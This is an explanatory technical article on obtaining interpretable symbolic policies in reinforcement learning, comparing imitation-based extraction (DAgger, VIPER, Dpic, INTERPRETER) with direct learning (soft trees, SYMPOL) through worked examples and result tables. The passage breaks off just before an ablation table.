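# Extracting symbolic policies from trained reinforcement learning agents versus learning them directly

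## Policies, symbolic policies and two ways to obtain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect reward from its surroundings. The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action. In most current work the policy is a neural network, which may choose excellent actions but has thousands or millions of numerical weights that are hard for a person to interpret. A symbolic policy also maps states to actions, but in a form that a person can read and a machine can check, such as a decision tree, a short program, a formula or a list of logic rules. Researchers obtain symbolic policies in two ways. Extraction fits a symbolic policy to the actions of a trained network. Direct learning optimises the symbolic policy against the reward, without a network to imitate.

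### States, actions, reward and return

The mountain-car task is small enough to write out in full. A car sits in a valley and must reach the top of the right-hand hill. In the version that the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* specifies, the state consists of two numbers, the position x (between −1.2 and 0.6) and the velocity v (between −0.07 and 0.07). The action is a push a, from −1 for full left to 1 for full right. At every step the simulator computes

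v′ = v + 0.0015a − 0.0025 cos(3x)
x′ = x + v′

The slope can reduce the car's velocity by up to 0.0025 per step, while the engine can add at most 0.0015. A car that starts at rest near the valley floor and only pushes right therefore stalls on the way up. It has to rock back and forth to build speed. Each step subtracts 0.1a² from the total reward, and reaching x = 0.45 adds 100. A run ends there or after 999 steps.

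A task of this kind is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. Often a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks later rewards at each step; OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on the field, explains that discounting also keeps the sum finite when a run has no end. A reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

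J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the average runs over starting states and over any chance in the environment or the policy. Without discounting, a mountain-car run that reaches the goal has a return of 100 − 0.1Σa². A return of 94 thus corresponds to a car that gets to the top and spends six points on pushing.

Algorithms also need to grade single states and actions. The value Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The Q-value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π afterwards:

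Qπ(s, a) = E[r + γVπ(s′)].

The advantage is the difference, Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s).

A toy problem from Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, makes these concrete. The agent moves on a grid of four cells, and only actions taken in the bottom-right cell earn reward. Suppose the reward there is 1 and γ is 0.99. Under an optimal policy, the goal cell has value 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the cell above it 99, and the top-left cell 98.01. In the cell above the goal, the Q-value of moving down is 99 and that of moving left is 0.99 × 98.01, about 97. Moving left therefore has an advantage of about −2, which means that making that mistake once lowers the return by about 2. This loss can differ greatly between states, so two policies that disagree equally often with a third may earn very different returns.

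### The symbolic languages

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained decision trees on mountain car with SYMPOL, their method for learning a tree directly from reward (*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*). The main rule of the tree they show is to push left when the velocity is negative and right when it is positive. Pushing in the direction of travel adds speed on every swing until the car clears the hill. The position mainly determines how hard to push, which reduces the penalty for pushing. SYMPOL's trees for this task averaged 23.4 nodes and a return of 94, compared with 95 for neural networks.

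In a decision tree, each internal node holds a test and each leaf holds an action, so every state follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. The tree's depth is the length of its longest path. SYMPOL's trees are axis-aligned, meaning each test compares one feature with one threshold, as in "v ≤ 0". On the four-cell grid, the single-test tree "if x ≤ 1, go right; otherwise, go down" is already optimal.

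An oblique tree can test a weighted sum of features. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) extract trees whose tests can use the difference between two features. For an Atari game, one such test subtracts the player's previous x-coordinate from the current one and compares the result with a threshold, which amounts to a test of speed. An axis-aligned tree tests one feature at a time, so it can only approximate this slanted boundary with a staircase of tests. Their method, INTERPRETER, then rewrites the tree as a Python program of if-else statements, so the difference between trees and programs is partly one of notation.

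Soft trees replace the yes-or-no test with a graded one. Marton and colleagues compare two root nodes for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The hard tree tests whether "pole velocity ≤ −0.800". The soft tree computes σ(−1.14s₀ − 0.30s₁ + 0.94s₂ + 0.11s₃ + 0.99), where s₀ to s₃ are the four state features and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to between 0 and 1. When all four features are zero, σ(0.99) is about 0.73, so one branch receives a weight of 0.73 and the other 0.27. The output blends all the leaves in proportion to such weights, so a reader has to follow every path at once. This makes soft trees more useful as a step towards a hard tree than as a final product. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that converting a soft tree to a hard one reduces performance.

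Programs can contain whole controllers as building blocks. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the policy for a simulated racing car's accelerator checks conditions on the current sensor readings and then picks one of several PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering device that computes an action from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The program uses two of the car's 29 sensors, which measure its position on the track and its engine speed. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) explains that the expression peek(h_RPM, −1), for example, fetches the latest reading of engine speed.

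A formula computes the action by arithmetic. For mountain car, a = 15v would express much the same idea as SYMPOL's tree, with a push that grows with the speed. Logic rules use named relations. The rule "if X is an enemy and X is close to the agent, then jump" applies to any object X, so it works for any number of enemies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which has the same title as the earlier survey by Milani and colleagues, covers both these first-order rules and fuzzy rules, in which a state can belong to a category such as "fast" to a degree. Plain logic rules are awkward for continuous quantities, and Marton and colleagues prefer trees partly because a tree can compare a feature with a threshold.

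A language and a size limit together define a policy class, the set of all policies that can be written in that language within that limit. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines its programmatic class as the policies that a domain-specific language can represent parsimoniously. The size limit affects how readable a policy is as much as the language does. A full tree of depth 7 has 255 nodes and would be slow to read, though SYMPOL's trees averaged only about 50 nodes after pruning on the control tasks.

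### Why a tree has no useful gradient

Neural networks learn through small adjustments to their weights. The training algorithm computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's output at a sampled state, then moves the weights in the direction expected to increase return.

In a mountain-car tree with the test v ≤ τ and τ = 0, a sampled state with v = 0.02 fails the test. Raising τ to 0.001 changes neither the result nor the action, so the action's derivative with respect to τ is zero. The action jumps only when τ reaches 0.02, where the derivative does not exist. The choice of feature has no derivative either, because "position" and "velocity" are discrete options with nothing between them. Leaves are an exception because they can hold action probabilities or the average size of a push, which can be trained with gradients. Gradient training can therefore adjust what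 a tree does in each region of the state space, but not the boundaries of those regions.

The expected return may vary smoothly with the threshold τ, since a slightly different τ changes the action in only a small share of states. But a standard policy-gradient algorithm estimates the gradient from the derivative of the policy's output at sampled states. The derivative with respect to τ is zero at nearly all of them, so the algorithm cannot make use of this smoothness.

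Labelled examples mostly remove this difficulty. Given a table of states and the right action for each, a standard tree-fitting algorithm such as CART can choose thresholds by how well they separate the labels, without needing a gradient. Reward doesn't provide these labels, because it reflects the combined effect of an action and everything that follows. In mountain car, for example, a well-timed push to the left may help the car reach the goal only many steps later. Extraction methods get the labels from a trained agent, while direct methods learn without them.

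The constants in a formula often have gradients, and Milani and colleagues list logic formulations that permit differentiable learning. Kohler, Akrour and Preux cite a conjecture that all interpretable policy classes are equally hard to train because they are non-differentiable, but these examples suggest it is too strong as a general claim. The languages do share a discrete structure (which features, operators or predicates appear, and in what order) that a gradient cannot change without some kind of relaxation.

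### What each route needs

Extraction gets the missing labels from a trained network. A researcher trains the network (the teacher) with any reinforcement learning algorithm, records the actions it chooses in many states, and fits a symbolic policy (the student) to these state-action pairs. Milani and colleagues describe this as a classification problem in which the teacher's action is the label. VIPER, which fits decision trees, is the best-known method of this type.

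Extraction depends on the quality of the teacher. In the INTERPRETER experiments, trees scored poorly when their teacher's training had not converged. Extraction also depends on which states are labelled, because a student trained only on states from its teacher's own runs may choose wrong actions in other states. The fitting step improves agreement with the teacher, which Kohler and colleagues call a surrogate objective because it is not the return. The usual measure of agreement is fidelity, the share of states, weighted by how often they occur, in which student and teacher choose the same action. A fidelity of 99% does not determine the return, because the remaining 1% may contain the states where a wrong action has a large negative advantage.

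Direct learning needs no teacher, but it must optimise a discontinuous policy from reward. One can soften the tests during training and harden them afterwards, or keep them hard and use an approximate gradient, as SYMPOL does. Other methods use evolutionary search over trees or formulas. CUSTARD, which Milani and colleagues describe, adds tree-building steps to the agent's actions. Direct methods often use neural networks too; SYMPOL, for example, uses one to estimate values during training. A method is still direct as long as the symbolic policy does not copy a trained policy. A soft tree hardened after training is a borderline case, because training optimised only the soft version for reward.

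Researchers use both routes, and their preference seems to vary with the policy's language. The 2025 survey lists ten works that learn a tree directly as the policy and seventeen that fit one to a trained agent. For rules, it lists twelve works that learn them directly and two that fit them to a trained agent.

### Three costs

A student usually earns less than its teacher, and the shortfall has two sources that call for different remedies. Let T be the teacher, S the student and Π the policy class, and let J*(Π) be the highest expected return of any policy in Π. Then

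J(T) − J(S) = [J(T) − J*(Π)] + [J*(Π) − J(S)].

The difference J(T) − J*(Π) is the performance lost by restricting the policy to the class Π, for example to axis-aligned trees of depth 5, even if the best policy in the class is chosen. Raising the size limit never increases this loss. The difference J*(Π) − J(S) is the further performance lost because imitation produced S rather than the best policy in Π. It cannot be negative, because S belongs to Π.

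For a directly learned policy D, the cost of optimisation, J*(Π) − J(D), takes the place of the cost of imitation. It cannot be negative either. If both routes work in the same class, the cost of the class cancels out of the comparison:

J(D) − J(S) = cost of imitation − cost of optimisation.

Learning a symbolic policy directly produces a better policy than extracting one when copying the trained agent loses more performance than optimising from reward does. If the extracted tree and the directly learned tree differ in size, a comparison between them reflects the difference between their policy classes as well as the difference between the two methods.

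The return lost by restricting policies to a symbolic class can be negative, because a teacher need not be optimal. On mountain car, Marton and colleagues also extracted trees of depth at most 5 from trained networks. The trees averaged 97 and the networks 95. The best tree in that class must do at least as well as the extracted trees, so it beats the average network by at least two points. SYMPOL's depth limit was 7, which includes every tree of depth 5, so a return of 97 was available to it. It averaged 94, so optimising the tree directly lost at least three points. These results are weak evidence for or against either route, because the margins are slim, each method had only 25 test runs, and the networks and both kinds of tree all score in the nineties.

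Elsewhere the split is harder to make because J*(Π) is seldom known. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues found that no oblique tree they extracted matched its teacher on the Atari game Tennis or on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, even with 64 nodes. Perhaps no tree of that size can match the teacher, or perhaps one exists and imitation missed it. Narrowing this down would require either a measured return from a better tree of the same size or a task as small as the four-cell grid. In that grid, a single test is enough to choose optimal actions, so restricting policies to the class loses no return relative to an optimal teacher.

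## The case for extraction: train a network, then imitate it

The argument for extraction is that a good symbolic policy often exists but is hard to find. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) made this argument when it introduced VIPER. A tree can have as many nodes as the task needs, so in principle it can represent a very complex policy, but there is no good way to train it. The paper borrows a view from Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana's work on compressing large models, that deep networks do better than simpler models because they are better regularised (less prone to fit accidents of the training data) and therefore easier to train, not because they can represent more. If so, a network can use reinforcement learning to work out from delayed reward what to do in each state. Training a tree to imitate the network is then supervised learning,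 for which standard software exists.

Results on the cart-pole task give some support for extraction. VIPER found a tree with one test and two leaves that achieves the maximum return of 200. Bastani and colleagues compared it with fitted Q iteration, which repeatedly refits a tree policy to value estimates without a teacher. That method had reached only 104.3 after 200,000 runs, and the comparison counted the runs used to train VIPER's teacher toward VIPER's total. This is one early direct method on one task, so it is weak evidence of what direct learning can do today.

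The argument is also incomplete because a tree small enough to read may be unable to represent the network's policy, even if a tree of unlimited size can.

### Errors that compound

The simplest way to extract a policy is behaviour cloning, which fits the student only to a record of the teacher's own runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this often fails. Suppose a task lasts T steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and the student disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states that the teacher visits. The student's return can then fall short of the teacher's by as much as T²ε. The chance that the student leaves the teacher's path during a run is at most Tε. Once off the path, it is in states that its training data did not cover, and it may lose all the remaining reward,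 which is at most T. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the loss can reach 10 points out of 100, even though the student matches the teacher in 99.9% of the states the teacher visits.

Ross and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a racing game whose track floats in space. A linear controller learned to steer from images recorded while a human drove. The kart kept falling off, and more laps of training data did not help, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program, the student often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of standing right up against one.

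### DAgger

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. In the first round, the teacher acts and the student learns from the record, as in behaviour cloning. In later rounds, the student acts, and the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action it would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new student on all of it and repeats. At the end, it returns the student that did best in validation. The training set therefore includes the states that the student's mistakes lead to, along with the teacher's action in each. A trained network suits this procedure well because, unlike a human driver, it can quickly label as many states as needed.

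In the racing game, each round of DAgger added one lap of data, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the student learned to get unstuck and covered an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

The theoretical bound also improves. Let ε now be the share of errors in the states that the student itself visits, and let u be the most points that a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. The student then loses at most uTε. To see why, suppose the teacher replaces the student for the last step of a run, then for the last two, and so on until the teacher controls the whole run. Each of these T changes replaces one action, which makes a difference with an average probability of ε and changes the score by at most u. In the example above, with u = 1, the possible loss shrinks from 10 points to 0.1.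 DAgger achieves this bound up to a constant, given enough rounds and a strongly convex training loss (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum).

How much this helps depends on u. If the teacher can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the task lasts. But in cart-pole, one wrong push at a bad moment drops the pole and loses all later reward, so u is of order T and the bound returns to order T²ε.

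DAgger also cannot reduce ε below the error of the best policy in the class. If no tree of the permitted size matches the teacher in the states that arise, ε stays large no matter how many rounds DAgger runs.

### VIPER and its weights

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, although some cost far more than others. The teacher's advantage function A gives the exact price:

J(teacher) − J(student) = −E[A(s₀, a₀) + A(s₁, a₁) + …],

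where the states and actions come from the student's runs and, in a discounted task, later terms shrink by γ per step. Each term is what the student gives up by taking its own action once and leaving the rest to the teacher. This identity holds for any student, trees included.

VIPER makes use of the fact that many teachers come with Q-values as well as actions. It repeats the following round N times:

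1. Run the current tree for M episodes and record the states. In the first round, run the teacher instead.
2. Label each state with the teacher's action.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the collection, picking each state with a probability proportional to w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V and Q are the teacher's.
5. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.

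After the last round, VIPER tests all N trees and keeps the best.

The weight w(s) is the difference in Q-value between the teacher's action and the worst action. Suppose that in cart-pole the teacher pushes left when the pole is upright, with Q(left) = 100 and Q(right) = 99, so the weight is 1. When the pole is about to fall to the right, the teacher pushes right, with Q(right) = 95 and Q(left) = 5, so the weight is 90. Now suppose a small tree has no test left to separate these situations, and 42 recorded states share a leaf that can hold only one action. In 40 of them the pole is upright, and in 2 it is about to fall. A plain majority vote gives "left", which agrees with the teacher in 95% of these states but loses 2 × 90 = 180 points. In VIPER's resampled data, the falling states have a total weight of 180 against 40 for the upright ones, so they make up about 34 of every 42 draws. The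 leaf's action becomes "right", which is better despite agreeing with the teacher in only 5% of the states, because it loses 40 × 1 = 40 points.

For students with a convex training loss, Bastani and colleagues prove that DAgger with these weights, which they call Q-DAgger, loses at most Tε plus a small remainder. This bound is not directly comparable to DAgger's uTε because the two measure ε differently. DAgger's ε is a plain error rate, while Q-DAgger's weights each error by w(s), which can itself be of order T. Q-DAgger's bound is better when the student gets the critical states right and errs only where w(s) is small, because DAgger's bound multiplies every error by u, wherever it occurs.

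A corridor task in the same paper shows the difference. Stepping down near the left end gives a reward of T, and reaching the right end gives slightly less, T − α, with α below 1. The teacher walks left and steps down. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the step down, but gets no reward. A student that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but gets T − α. The first student makes fewer errors, but the second has a lower loss under VIPER's weighting.

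This guarantee does not carry over to trees, so the case for extracting them rests on experiments. The proof assumes a learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Bastani and colleagues had no such algorithm for decision trees, because their loss is not convex, and they describe the use of CART as a heuristic. CART also picks each split without looking ahead, so it can miss the best tree even for the data it has.

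### VIPER's trees

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues reported these returns:

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Toy version of Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong, with positions and speeds as features | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The teacher and the tree both get the highest possible return on every task except half-cheetah, where the tree keeps about 96% of the teacher's return but has nearly ten thousand nodes.

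The weights seemed to make the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, DAgger without weights needed 7,967 nodes to reach the full 21 points, while VIPER needed 769. To reach 20 points, they needed 3,459 and 127. Bastani and colleagues attribute the difference to VIPER's accuracy in critical states. They wanted compact trees mainly so that a solver could prove properties of them, and 769 nodes was small enough for that, though it is too many for a reader. Kohler and colleagues object that a person can trace a single decision through such a tree but cannot grasp how it chooses actions in general.

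### The advantage as a loss

VIPER's weight depends on the state but not on which wrong action the student takes. If a car can brake, coast or accelerate, with Q-values of 100, 99 and 10, the state gets a weight of 90, the gap between the best and worst actions. VIPER then treats coasting instead of braking as a serious mistake, although it lowers the Q-value by only 1.

*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives each action a cost equal to minus its advantage. In the example, the costs are 0 for braking, 1 for coasting and 90 for accelerating. The paper's method, Dpic, grows the tree to reduce the total cost, but it scores candidate splits by an entropy of the costs. If it used the total, all splits would score the same whenever no single split changed which action had the lowest cost, and the choice would be arbitrary.

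Dpic can do badly with small trees because the identity above sums advantages over the states in the student's runs, while Dpic collects its data from the teacher's runs. The two sets of states are nearly the same only when the tree is large. On cart-pole, trees of at most three nodes averaged 17.8 with Dpic and 175.7 with behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each disagreement with the teacher, which raises Dpic's three-node average to 175.7. At 31 nodes, the version without the penalty scored highest, averaging 199.2 compared with 190.0 for behaviour cloning.

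Across three classic control tasks and six tree sizes, Li and colleagues report that the best of their four Dpic variants, picked separately for each setting, had the highest return in 15 of 18 settings. The variant with only the penalty beat behaviour cloning in 11 settings, lost in six and tied in one, and they chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the returns. When they applied VIPER's weights to the teacher's runs, without DAgger's extra data, the trees scored below behaviour cloning in 13 settings. Fitting a tree to the teacher's Q-values and taking the action with the highest prediction failed almost completely. It averaged −200 on one task and −500 on another at every tree size.

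On Pong, with trees limited to 80 nodes, Dpic did about as well as VIPER, even though it used only the teacher's runs. Without the student's runs, VIPER's average score fell from 21.0 to −7.6. Labelling the student's states therefore clearly matters for VIPER, and advantage costs seem able to partly replace it. Dpic's trees also visited states more like the teacher's than VIPER's trees did. On two larger tasks, a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator, Dpic's trees came close to their teachers. Trees from behaviour cloning did too, and the differences were small compared with the spread between runs.

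Both VIPER and Dpic need Q-values, which many networks trained by policy gradients do not supply. When Q-values are missing, both methods instead use the log of the probability the network assigns to an action. This substitution assumes that the network's probabilities reflect its Q-values in a fixed way. If they do not, the weights measure the network's confidence, which can be high even in states where the choice of action matters little.

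### INTERPRETER and smaller trees

INTERPRETER, a 2024 method that turns oblique trees into Python programs, uses the DAgger or Q-DAgger loop but is designed to produce trees that a person can read and edit. It caps the number of leaves and removes features that never change, such as the fixed horizontal position of a paddle. Extraction takes a few minutes.

With as few as 16 nodes, INTERPRETER's trees could outperform their teachers on the classic control tasks and on the Atari games Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. In the MuJoCo physics engine, the trees matched their teachers on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, and failed on the other two, Walker2d and Hopper. One possible reason is that the walker and the hopper can fall over, which ends the run, so a single wrong action may lose all the remaining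 reward. In that situation, u is large and DAgger's bound is weakest.

Success on Atari depended on the symbolic language. Kohler and colleagues found that no axis-aligned tree came close to the teachers, even with many nodes. Success also depended on the teacher, because imitation cannot easily correct the noisy labels of a half-trained network, such as some of the deep Q-networks in these experiments.

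Poor fitting partly explains the failure on Tennis. After single trees fell short, Kohler and colleagues extracted two 32-node trees, one for when the player is above the net and one for when it is below, and joined them with a test on the difference between the player's and the opponent's positions. The combined tree outperformed the single 64-node tree. It is also an oblique tree of almost the same size, and INTERPRETER's language allows the joining test, so the ordinary extraction procedure missed a better tree that was available to it.

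The experiments with INTERPRETER also cast doubt on VIPER's weights. On the original Atari version of Pong, trees of equal size performed about the same with and without the weights, which contradicts the tenfold saving reported in 2018. Kohler and colleagues suggest that the teacher's Q-values may have been inaccurate, that oblique tests may have made the weights unnecessary, or that limiting leaves instead of depth may have changed the comparison.

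### Evidence from larger samples

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of extraction so far in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They fitted roughly 40,000 students to networks that others had trained. The students were linear policies, axis-aligned and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and small neural networks. DAgger clearly outperformed behaviour cloning on classic control and MuJoCo, as the theory predicts. On Atari, they compared only DAgger and its weighted version, Q-DAgger. Q-DAgger did better, so the value of the weights remains unsettled.

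The students almost always matched their teachers on classic control. On MuJoCo and Atari they fell short on average, even with the best imitation method for each. These averages include trees with as few as four nodes, so they understate what a well-chosen student can do. When Kohler and colleagues took the best student of each kind, some fairly simple policies solved Pong and HalfCheetah, but none solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state features. Trees tended to be the best students on Atari, and small networks on classic control. This fits the view that extraction works when the student's language suits the task, and that an easily trained teacher does not make up for an unsuitable language.

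Other researchers have changed the student or the setting. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that a variant of MoËT, which divides the states among several trees, outperforms VIPER in fidelity and reward. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to teams of agents. Extracting each agent's tree separately captures coordination poorly, so MAVIPER grows the trees together, one level at a time, and drops training states in which too few of the trees would match their teachers. The jointly grown trees, with a maximum depth of six, coordinated better than separate ones in three simulated environments. NDPS and PROPEL apply related ideas to programs.

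Two papers from 2026 apply extraction to larger systems. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a tree with 100 leaves to a network that reconfigures a power grid. The tree matched the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states, compared with 63.3% for a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 much larger trees. If any of the three top-ranked actions counts as a match, the tree's agreement rises to 99.9%. How much the remaining disagreements matter depends on how far apart those actions are in value. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees of depth 15, with about 1,800 tests each, for a team of communicating agents. A solver may be able to handle trees of that size, but a person would struggle to read them.

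One way to shrink such trees is to use the reward again after imitation. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) starts from trees extracted with the method of Kohler and colleagues, prunes them step by step and measures performance after each step. A user can then choose a tree's size based on how much return it loses, whereas the fitting step optimizes only agreement with the teacher.

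Very small trees remain the hardest case for extraction. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) argues that a small tree fitted to a complex policy can use its limited capacity badly, and cites evidence that the direct method CUSTARD significantly outperforms VIPER at small sizes. A network may vary its actions in ways that add little reward, and a small tree can use several of its few nodes to reproduce that variation. VIPER's weights and Dpic's costs reduce this problem by marking which disagreements with the network matter. But both methods still evaluate each action as if the network will choose all the later ones, so a simpler strategy that a small tree could follow from start to finish may be scored as a series of mistakes.

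## The case for learning the symbolic policy directly from reward

Direct learning scores a small tree by the return it earns when it makes every decision itself, so a simple strategy that works from start to finish gets full credit.

Marton and colleagues argue for direct learning because it avoids converting a trained network into a tree. Extraction leaves a researcher with two policies, the network and the tree. If the researcher deploys the network, the tree may be an inaccurate account of its behaviour. Deploying the tree instead avoids this problem but may sacrifice some return. With direct learning, the researcher optimises, reads and deploys the same policy.

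A direct method also can't inherit a teacher's failure. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) reports such a failure on Navigation3D, where an agent crosses a three-dimensional grid and each cell has its own chance of making it vanish. The deep Q-network teacher scored 0, and so did the tree that VIPER extracted from it, while the paper's direct method, DTPO, learned a tree that scored 49.3. A network trained with a different algorithm scored 53.2, so extraction might also have worked with a better teacher.

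*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu et al., 2026) adds that direct search can find a good policy even in a language too restricted to approximate a network's behaviour.

These arguments are about the objective of direct learning and don't establish how well it achieves that objective. A tree's thresholds and features have no useful gradient, so each method below works around this problem. Most of the methods need only sampled runs, but exact solvers need the task's full transition probabilities.

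### Soft trees and what hardening costs

Several gradient methods for trees build on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. The agent acts for a while, and a second model, the critic, helps to estimate the advantage Â of each action taken. PPO then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

min(RÂ, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â),

where R is the action's new probability divided by its old one. When Â is positive, a larger R raises this quantity only until R reaches 1 + ε. With the typical ε of 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.5 gains nothing from going above 0.6 in the same round of updates. The limit stops a few lucky runs from overturning the policy.

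PPO needs a policy with useful derivatives, and soft trees provide them. Andrew Silva and colleagues trained soft trees with PPO in 2020, as Vos and Verwer recount. To make the tree readable, one then has to limit each node to one feature, each state to one branch and each leaf to one action.

The soft cart-pole root shown earlier, σ(−1.14s₀ − 0.30s₁ + 0.94s₂ + 0.11s₃ + 0.99), illustrates the problem. Suppose hardening keeps only the feature with the largest absolute weight, which is s₀, the cart's position. Setting −1.14s₀ + 0.99 to zero gives the test "s₀ ≤ 0.87", which uses no information about the pole. Hardening also changes the routing. When all four features are zero, the soft root gives one branch a weight of 0.73, and the hard root gives it 1.

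Such changes compound with depth. If a state meets a 73-to-27 split at each of seven levels, the favoured leaf supplies 0.73⁷, or about 11%, of the soft tree's output. After hardening, it supplies all of the output. PPO optimised the blend for reward, and training did not require that leaf to work alone. Hardening is therefore lossy too, and in one respect cruder than extraction. DAgger fits the student to the states that the student visits, while this kind of hardening rounds off the parameters without using any state data.

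Marton and colleagues measured the loss on five control tasks. Their returns, with those of neural networks and SYMPOL's trees for comparison, were:

| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (maximum 500) | 500 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −124 | −221 | −57 |
| Mountain car | 95 | −4 | −10 | 94 |
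| Pendulum | −191 | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |

On cart-pole, the soft tree balanced the pole for the full 500 steps, and the hardened tree balanced it for about a quarter of that. On mountain car, hardening could not lower performance much because the soft tree had not solved the task. On DistShift, a grid world with lava to avoid, the score fell only from 0.954 to 0.932.

Marton and colleagues obtained these results with a modified version of Silva and colleagues' method. Their version trained each node to rely on fewer features, which should have reduced the loss from hardening. After pruning, the hardened trees averaged 16.5 nodes, with only three on mountain car, so part of the loss may come from the trees having so few nodes. According to Vos and Verwer, a different relaxation reduces the hardening error, but it needs linear functions in the leaves for small trees to perform well, and such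 leaves are harder to read.

### SYMPOL: hard tests with a substitute gradient

SYMPOL keeps the tree hard throughout training and replaces only the gradient. It first rewrites the tree as arithmetic. Each test i outputs Sᵢ, which is 1 if the state passes and 0 if it fails. Each leaf has an indicator, which is the product of Sᵢ for the tests passed on its path and 1 − Sᵢ for the tests failed. In a tree of depth 2, the leaf reached by passing the root test and failing the next has the indicator S₁(1 − S₂), which equals 1 if S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 0, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the sum of all leaf actions, each multiplied by its indicator. Exactly one indicator equals 1 in any state, so the sum equals the action of a single leaf, as in an ordinary tree.

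The choice of feature also has to become numerical. Every node stores one weight and one threshold per feature. A step called hardmax sets the largest weight to 1 and the others to 0, which gives a vector ι, and the node computes

S = round(σ(ι·s − ι·τ)),

where s is the state and τ the vector of thresholds. Since ι contains a single 1, the expression in brackets is one feature minus its own threshold. For cart-pole, a tree of depth 7 has 127 nodes and four features, so SYMPOL trains 508 feature weights and 508 thresholds, although the tree uses only 127 of each at any moment.

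Neither rounding nor hardmax has a useful derivative, so SYMPOL uses a straight-through gradient, which applies both steps when the tree acts and skips them when the algorithm computes derivatives. In the mountain-car test with τ = 0, a state with v = 0.02 gives σ(0.02) = 0.505. When the tree acts, this rounds to 1, and the tree takes that branch completely. The true derivative of the rounded value is zero, which PPO could not use to move the threshold, so the algorithm uses the slope of σ instead, which is about 0.25 here.

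The same device lets training change which feature a node uses. Without the hardmax, the derivative for a feature's weight is proportional to the feature's value minus its threshold, so the weight of an unused feature can grow until it exceeds the current feature's weight. The same formula gives the threshold of an unused feature no gradient, so a feature that takes over a node starts with the threshold it had when the node last used it.

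The drawback is that the gradient comes from a smooth function, not the one the tree computes, so following it need not raise the return. In mountain car, velocity stays between −0.07 and 0.07, and the slope of σ is close to 0.25 throughout that range. Unless the features are rescaled, a state far from the threshold affects the threshold's update about as much as one right beside it, even though a small shift could change the action only in the nearer state. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, sees an advantage over CART that may outweigh this drawback. CART chooses one split at a time and never revises it, while gradient descent adjusts all the splits together.

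Training is fragile because a change to the tree's root can send a large share of states down different paths, which changes the data for the next update. SYMPOL addresses this in three ways. It repeatedly doubles the number of steps the agent takes between updates, up to 128 times the initial number, so that training is fast early on and uses more varied experience later. It increases the batch size at the same rate to make the gradient less noisy. It also applies weight decay to the feature weights and leaf values, but not the thresholds, so that early choices of feature can still be reversed.

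The critic remains an ordinary neural network, since nobody needs to read it.

To see which parts matter, Marton and colleagues removed them one at a time. In the last column, 1 marks the best version on each task and 0 roughly the worst:

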